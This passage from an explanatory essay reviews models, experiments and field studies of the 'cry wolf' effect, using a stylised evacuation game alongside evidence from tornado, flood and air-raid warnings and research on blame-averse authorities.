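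An occupant can easily forget to count quiet days as evidence. If she revised her belief only after alarms, she would end up distrusting a good detector. Half of the better detector's alarms are false, and she would divide the odds that she has the better detector by 4 after each false alarm but multiply them by only 1.5 after each real one.

The officer can also end the learning early. An order that everyone ignores wastes 0.01, so an officer who was free to choose and cared only about the present would stop giving orders after the first false alarm. The occupant could then infer nothing about the panel from silence and would get no further evidence about the detector, so a single mistake could permanently put a good alarm out of use. An officer who looks ahead might keep giving orders that nobody obeys, so that occupants can see how often the alarm is right.

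*A model evaluating effect of disaster warning issuance conditions* (Uchida, 2012) cites Sorensen's conclusion that a false alarm does not make people less likely to respond to later warnings if they understand the reason for it, although frequent repetition may still reduce their response. The learning model predicts the effect of an explanation, because occupants who are told that a contractor leaned on the button learn nothing about the detector's accuracy from that alarm.

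According to Down To Earth's *False alerts — like the one sent during the Greater Los Angeles wildfires*, the authorities in Los Angeles took 22 minutes to correct a false alert in January 2025, while those in Ontario took 108 minutes in 2020. But in Los Angeles, technical faults kept producing false alerts after the correction, which gave people a better reason to doubt the system than the original mistake had.

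### Doubts about the authority's motives

An occupant who trusts the detector may still doubt the officer. Suppose the occupant thinks the officer is equally likely to be sincere, giving orders only after alarms, or to give them after 21.9 percent of all-clears too. If the detector were perfect, one false alarm would prove the officer insincere. At an accuracy of 0.8, sincere officers also give false alarms, so one lowers the occupant's belief in the officer's sincerity only from 0.5 to 0.35, and a few quiet days would restore it.

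Benabou and Laroque (1989), in *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets*, studied this problem with market insiders and financial gurus. They extended Sobel's 1985 model of strategic communication to senders whose private information is noisy. The noise makes it harder for the public to learn whether an announcement was honest, so an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out. They concluded that it may be necessary to restrict trading by insiders where people can't easily verify honesty. For the safety officer, the equivalent would be removing her reason to mislead, since her record alone can't keep her honest.

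### Authorities that look ahead

If occupants learn from experience, every order affects how they will respond to the next one. Alizamir, de Véricourt and Wang (2020), in *Warning Against Recurring Risks*, model this problem with the World Health Organization's pandemic alerts in mind. An agency privately receives early information about recurring dangers and warns a stakeholder who can take precautions. Its reputation is the stakeholder's belief about how accurate the agency's information is. The agency wants a proper response today, but also wants to keep its reputation for future events.

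The agency tells the whole truth only when its reputation is moderate. It plays down the danger when its reputation is low and sometimes exaggerates it when its reputation is high. Both distortions grow as its reputation gets closer to the moderate range.

The learning example helps explain both kinds of distortion. An occupant who puts the probability that the detector is the better one at 0.2 will ignore the next order, so giving it can only affect the officer's record. If the detector's accuracy is 0.8, there is usually no fire even after a threat signal, so the officer is more likely to look right by staying silent. If the occupant instead puts the probability of the better detector at 0.9, she will still obey after two false alarms in a row. The officer can then give an order on weak evidence and still be obeyed next time if it proves to be a false alarm.

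A warning that works can also damage the authority's reputation. *Public Warnings in Counterterrorism Operations* (Bakshi and Pinker, 2018) considers a terrorist who may postpone an attack when the public is on alert, so people see a warning but no attack and may think it was a false alarm. Suppose the threat in the learning example is an arsonist, and an alarm frightens him off half the time. After an alarm with no fire, an occupant who allows for this should lower her belief in the better detector only to 0.26, while one who overlooks it will lower it to 0.2.

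In Bakshi and Pinker's equilibrium, the prospect of false alarms can lead to long periods of continuous warning or to more attacks at lower warning levels, even if the defender is competent and has no political motives. They recommend deciding on warnings separately from security deployments. They also find that a higher cost of warnings can make warnings more frequent, whereas a higher cost made the safety officer's orders rarer. The officer's remedy may therefore fail against an opponent who reacts to warnings.

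An adversary might delay an attack on purpose so that the public stops listening to warnings. *Crying about a strategic wolf* (Kolb and Conitzer, 2020) studies an expert who receives a noisy signal in each period about whether an attack is feasible, and whose warnings are cheap talk. Delays make people wearier of warnings, but they also make the expert less tempted to exaggerate, since she wants to avoid too many false alarms. The second effect can be strong enough to leave both the expert and the decision maker better off than if the adversary didn't behave strategically. These results don't apply to smoke detectors, because the timing of a fire doesn't depend on whether occupants still trust the alarm.

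### Experiments with repeated warnings

In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) tested how people respond to a long series of forecasts that are often wrong. In each of 100 rounds, a participant could pay a cost or risk losing 100 tokens. The cost was 75 tokens for half of the 240 students in the first study and 25 for the other half. The probability of the loss changed every round and averaged 50 percent. Depending on the treatment, participants saw this probability, a recommendation to pay or take the risk, both, or neither.

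Without a forecast, it is best to take the risk when the cost is 75 and to pay when it is 25. Bolton and Katok call this choice the status quo action and the opposite choice the siren action, which is right only when the forecast supports it. The table shows how often participants chose the action that the forecast implied.

| Cost and best action | No forecast | Probability | Recommendation | Both |
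|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75: pay (siren) | 22% | 88% | 62% | 82% |
| 75: take the risk (status quo) | 77% | 81% | 86% | 83% |
| 25: take the risk (siren) | 28% | 94% | 68% | 91% |
| 25: pay (status quo) | 70% | 78% | 87% | 83% |

The first row is the closest to an evacuation order, because participants had to give up something substantial. Giving them a recommendation alone worked much less well there than giving them a probability.

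Participants also became less willing to follow siren advice as the number of wrong forecasts grew. Bolton and Katok's estimates imply that each earlier wrong forecast reduced the odds of following it by about 5 percent when participants could see the probability, and by about 9 percent when they saw only a recommendation.

Bolton and Katok's result is weaker evidence about false alarms than it seems, because they count every wrong forecast as a false alarm. If the loss probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the paper's benchmark implies, then at a cost of 75 about nine in ten wrong forecasts favoured the status quo, so most of the "false alarms" were losses that the forecast had failed to predict. The advice also came from a fixed rule rather than a strategic sender.

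The experiment is more useful as a test of whether people lose trust in a source they have no reason to doubt. The instructions told participants that following the advice would earn them the most money on average. Anyone who believed this had no reason to follow it less after a mistake. In a second study with 118 students, Bolton and Katok explained exactly how the rule worked to some of them, but this made little difference. So doubt about how the advice was produced doesn't seem to be the main reason for the decline.

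Some people may repeat what worked last time, as Uchida's simulation of landslide warnings assumes. In the simulation, a resident's probability of evacuating next time falls by a fixed proportion if no harmful landslide follows a warning, and rises after a real disaster. Average compliance therefore drifts towards the share of warnings that prove right. If the safety officer gave only sincere orders with a detector of accuracy 0.8, compliance would drift towards 31 percent, although every occupant would do best to obey every order. *Warning* (2026) also mentions that people who decide from experience are not sensitive enough to rare outcomes. Someone who has obeyed ten alarms without seeing a fire may underrate the danger at the eleventh without doubting the officer.

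An experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn, described in Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), varied the number of false alarms directly. The 354 psychology students played the role of a company that salts roads. Salting cost $1,000 a day, and failing to salt before a freeze brought a $5,000 penalty, so salting was worthwhile if the probability of a freeze was above 0.2, the same threshold as the occupant's. Some participants received advice on when to salt. In one condition, 29 of 45 recommendations to salt were false alarms (64 percent), and in another, 38 of 56 were (68 percent).

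Participants who received more false alarms trusted the forecasts less, followed the advice less often and made worse decisions. Even with the higher false-alarm rate, about a third of the recommendations were right, so following them was still a good policy on average. But the effect of false alarms was moderate, and adding the probability of a freeze to the forecast improved compliance more than removing false alarms did. *Socio-meteorology* (2021), a paper on flood warnings, draws the opposite conclusion from the same experiment, that the effect was too small to suggest that fewer false alarms would significantly increase compliance. Since the two false-alarm rates differed by only four percentage points, we can't learn much from the experiment about what a large reduction would do.

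Missed events seem to affect behaviour differently from false alarms. In an online experiment by Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, reported in the science magazine Nautilus, participants decided how many points to spend on protection over ten seasons. They spent less when forecasts gave many false alarms than when forecasts were more accurate. When forecasts often missed extreme seasons, participants spent more, whether or not there was a warning, because they stopped trusting forecasts of safety.

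The learning example can't produce this pattern, because a missed threat makes the occupant less likely to obey the next order, exactly as a false alarm does. The example uses a single accuracy figure for the detector, so she must conclude from a missed threat that its alarms are unreliable too. A real occupant might conclude only that silence is unsafe, or that threats are more common than she thought.

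People don't always distinguish between the two kinds of error, however. Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, asked participants in a laboratory how much they would pay for warnings with different error rates. Participants paid less for worse warnings, but didn't reduce their payments as much as they should have. When the danger was unlikely, they gave too little weight to the cost of false alarms. Neither their attitude to risk nor their skill with Bayes' rule could fully explain this. A rule of thumb that treats all errors alike fitted their choices best.

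### Tornadoes, floods and air raids

False alarms in real disasters can lead to deaths if people ignore the next warning. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) used data on tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to compare areas of the United States with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of warnings that no tornado follows. A rise of one standard deviation in the ratio was associated with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths and 14 to 32 percent more expected injuries. Longer warning times reduced casualties by about as much, which suggests that the National Weather Service couldn't save lives by accepting more false alarms in order to detect more tornadoes.

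The link between false alarms and deaths doesn't show how people came to respond less. If they learned from experience, those who live with more false alarms should know it, but surveys disagree about whether they do. *Does the Performance of a Flood Early Warning System Affect Casualties* (Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima, 2025) summarises three American studies of tornado warnings. Ripberger and colleagues found that residents of areas with more false alarms noticed them, that those who noticed them trusted the weather service less, and that those with less trust were less willing to act. Trainor and colleagues found that residents took less protective action where false alarms were more common, but that the false alarm ratio they perceived was not significantly related to the actual one. Lim and colleagues found that the actual ratio had no significant effect on perceptions or action. In their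 survey of more than 4,000 people, those who believed that false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter.

The finding by Trainor and colleagues is puzzling for a theory of learning. People may have formed a habit from the record of false alarms without being able to estimate the false alarm rate. Or the areas may differ in some other way that affects both the warnings and the response.

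Kotani and colleagues did a similar analysis of the 2018 floods in western Japan. Across 127 municipalities, a higher false-alarm ratio was associated with more deaths, more injuries and greater property losses. Missed floods showed no such association, and injuries were, if anything, fewer where missed floods were more common. But the false-alarm ratios were available only for whole prefectures, so the 127 municipalities share four values, and any other difference between the four prefectures could explain the result. The ratios also come from the 2018 floods themselves, so Kotani and colleagues had to assume that earlier warnings were about as accurate. The study is consistent with the American results on casualties but adds little to them.

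In *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 997 residents of Kyushu, a Japanese region where flood warnings are frequent. As in the studies by Trainor and Lim, the actual false alarm ratio had no significant relation to the ratio people perceived. People who perceived more false alarms were less likely to evacuate, but this association was weaker among those who felt positive emotions when a warning turned out to be false. Watanabe and colleagues suggest presenting a false alarm as a practice swing in baseball instead of a swing and a miss.

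*Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* used a survey of 419 people in Chiba, where the authorities had issued a heavy rain warning for a tropical storm in 2023, and found no significant effect of perceived false alarms on any protective action. The survey may have missed a modest effect because its sample was smaller. Causation in the Kyushu result could also run partly the other way, if people who stayed at home remember more false alarms because this justifies their decision.

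Location data from the war in Ukraine provide evidence of how people respond to repeated alerts, without relying on their memories. *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) uses data from 17 million devices to measure how quickly people took shelter after more than 3,000 alerts from a smartphone app that warns of attacks (details are in the working paper version, *Civil Response to Government Alerts Declines During Russian Invasion of Ukraine*). People responded sharply at first, and the paper estimates that their response prevented 35 to 45 percent of potential casualties during the period studied. The response then weakened. A sustained response could have prevented another 8 to 15 percent of the casualties in the later stages.

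The researchers found that neither learning about the alerts' accuracy nor finding better ways to shelter explained this decline. People responded least when they had been living under a long state of emergency, which suggests fatigue. Government messages that reminded people of the danger made them respond more.

The evacuation game can represent fatigue as a higher cost of leaving. *Behavioral Fatigue* (2020) notes many reports of people who died because they had stopped evacuating after several false alarms, and adds that evacuating is itself exhausting. If repeated trips down the stairs raised the occupant's cost of leaving from 0.2 to above 0.308, she would ignore even a sincere order while trusting the detector as much as before. Real alarms would tire her as much as false ones, so a more accurate detector would help only by making alarms rarer.

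*Use of mobile phone data to measure behavioral response* (2025) also found a weaker response to later alerts, using data from 580,000 devices during the February 2024 wildfires around Valparaíso, Chile. Connectivity in the warned areas dropped by 80 percent within an hour and a half of the first alerts, while later messages had less and less effect. But these alerts concerned real fires, and people who have already left can't leave again, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of false alarms.

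The town of Carnation, Washington, comes closer to Aesop's fable. A siren there warns residents if an upstream dam fails, and Nautilus reports that it gave eight false alarms in four years. After the first, in July 2020, cars jammed the roads out of town. Later, the mayor was alone at the evacuation site each time the siren sounded. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, while others said the experience had left them better prepared. Residents had good reason to doubt the system after so many false alarms and no real flood, so the learning model fits this case well.

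### Authorities that fear blame

Many authorities act as though false alarms reduce compliance, whether or not they do. *Socio-meteorology* cites work by Roulston and Smith showing that weather services' thresholds for issuing warnings make sense only if one accounts for the cry wolf effect.

People who could give a warning also worry about their reputations. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, including local policymakers, AI researchers and legal experts. Participants were reluctant to warn about unlikely but large-scale risks because they expected others to call them alarmist and blame them for wasting resources if nothing happened. They were more reluctant when they would be warning alone and when the risk was speculative.

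In the evacuation game, this fear of blame acts as a penalty the officer incurs only when an order turns out to be false. A penalty above about 0.007 stops her from ordering an evacuation after an all-clear, as a charge for unsupported orders can. If everyone obeys, she still orders evacuations after a threat signal until the penalty reaches 0.42. In this example, a moderate fear of blame would therefore solve the cry-wolf problem, and only a severe fear would stop her from giving sincere warnings.

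When a threat is unlikely, a much smaller penalty is enough to deter the officer. If her evidence put the probability of a threat at 0.03, she would still, on her own values, want to give an order that would be obeyed, but a penalty of just over 0.01 would deter her. Caviola and colleagues studied this kind of risk and propose letting experts warn anonymously, which would remove the penalty. Anonymity would also remove a reason to be careful, so it seems better suited to rare catastrophes than to everyday alarms.

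Fear of missing a threat, by contrast, pushes authorities to issue more warnings. Uchida argues that local authorities dread failing to warn of a disaster, so they may loosen their conditions for issuing warnings. Takáts, in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, finds the same pressure on banks, which must report suspicious transactions and face fines if they fail to report money laundering. Excessive fines lead banks to report less suspicious transactions, so the government gets less information even though it receives more reports.

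Suppose the safety officer receives an extra penalty whenever there is a threat and she has given no order. In the cry-wolf equilibrium, a penalty of 0.1 lowers compliance from 59 to 43 percent. An order after an all-clear now protects the officer as well as the occupants, so it is worth giving even if fewer of them obey. If the penalty is above 0.37, she gives an order whatever the panel shows, even if nobody obeys, to avoid the penalty, and the occupants ignore her orders.
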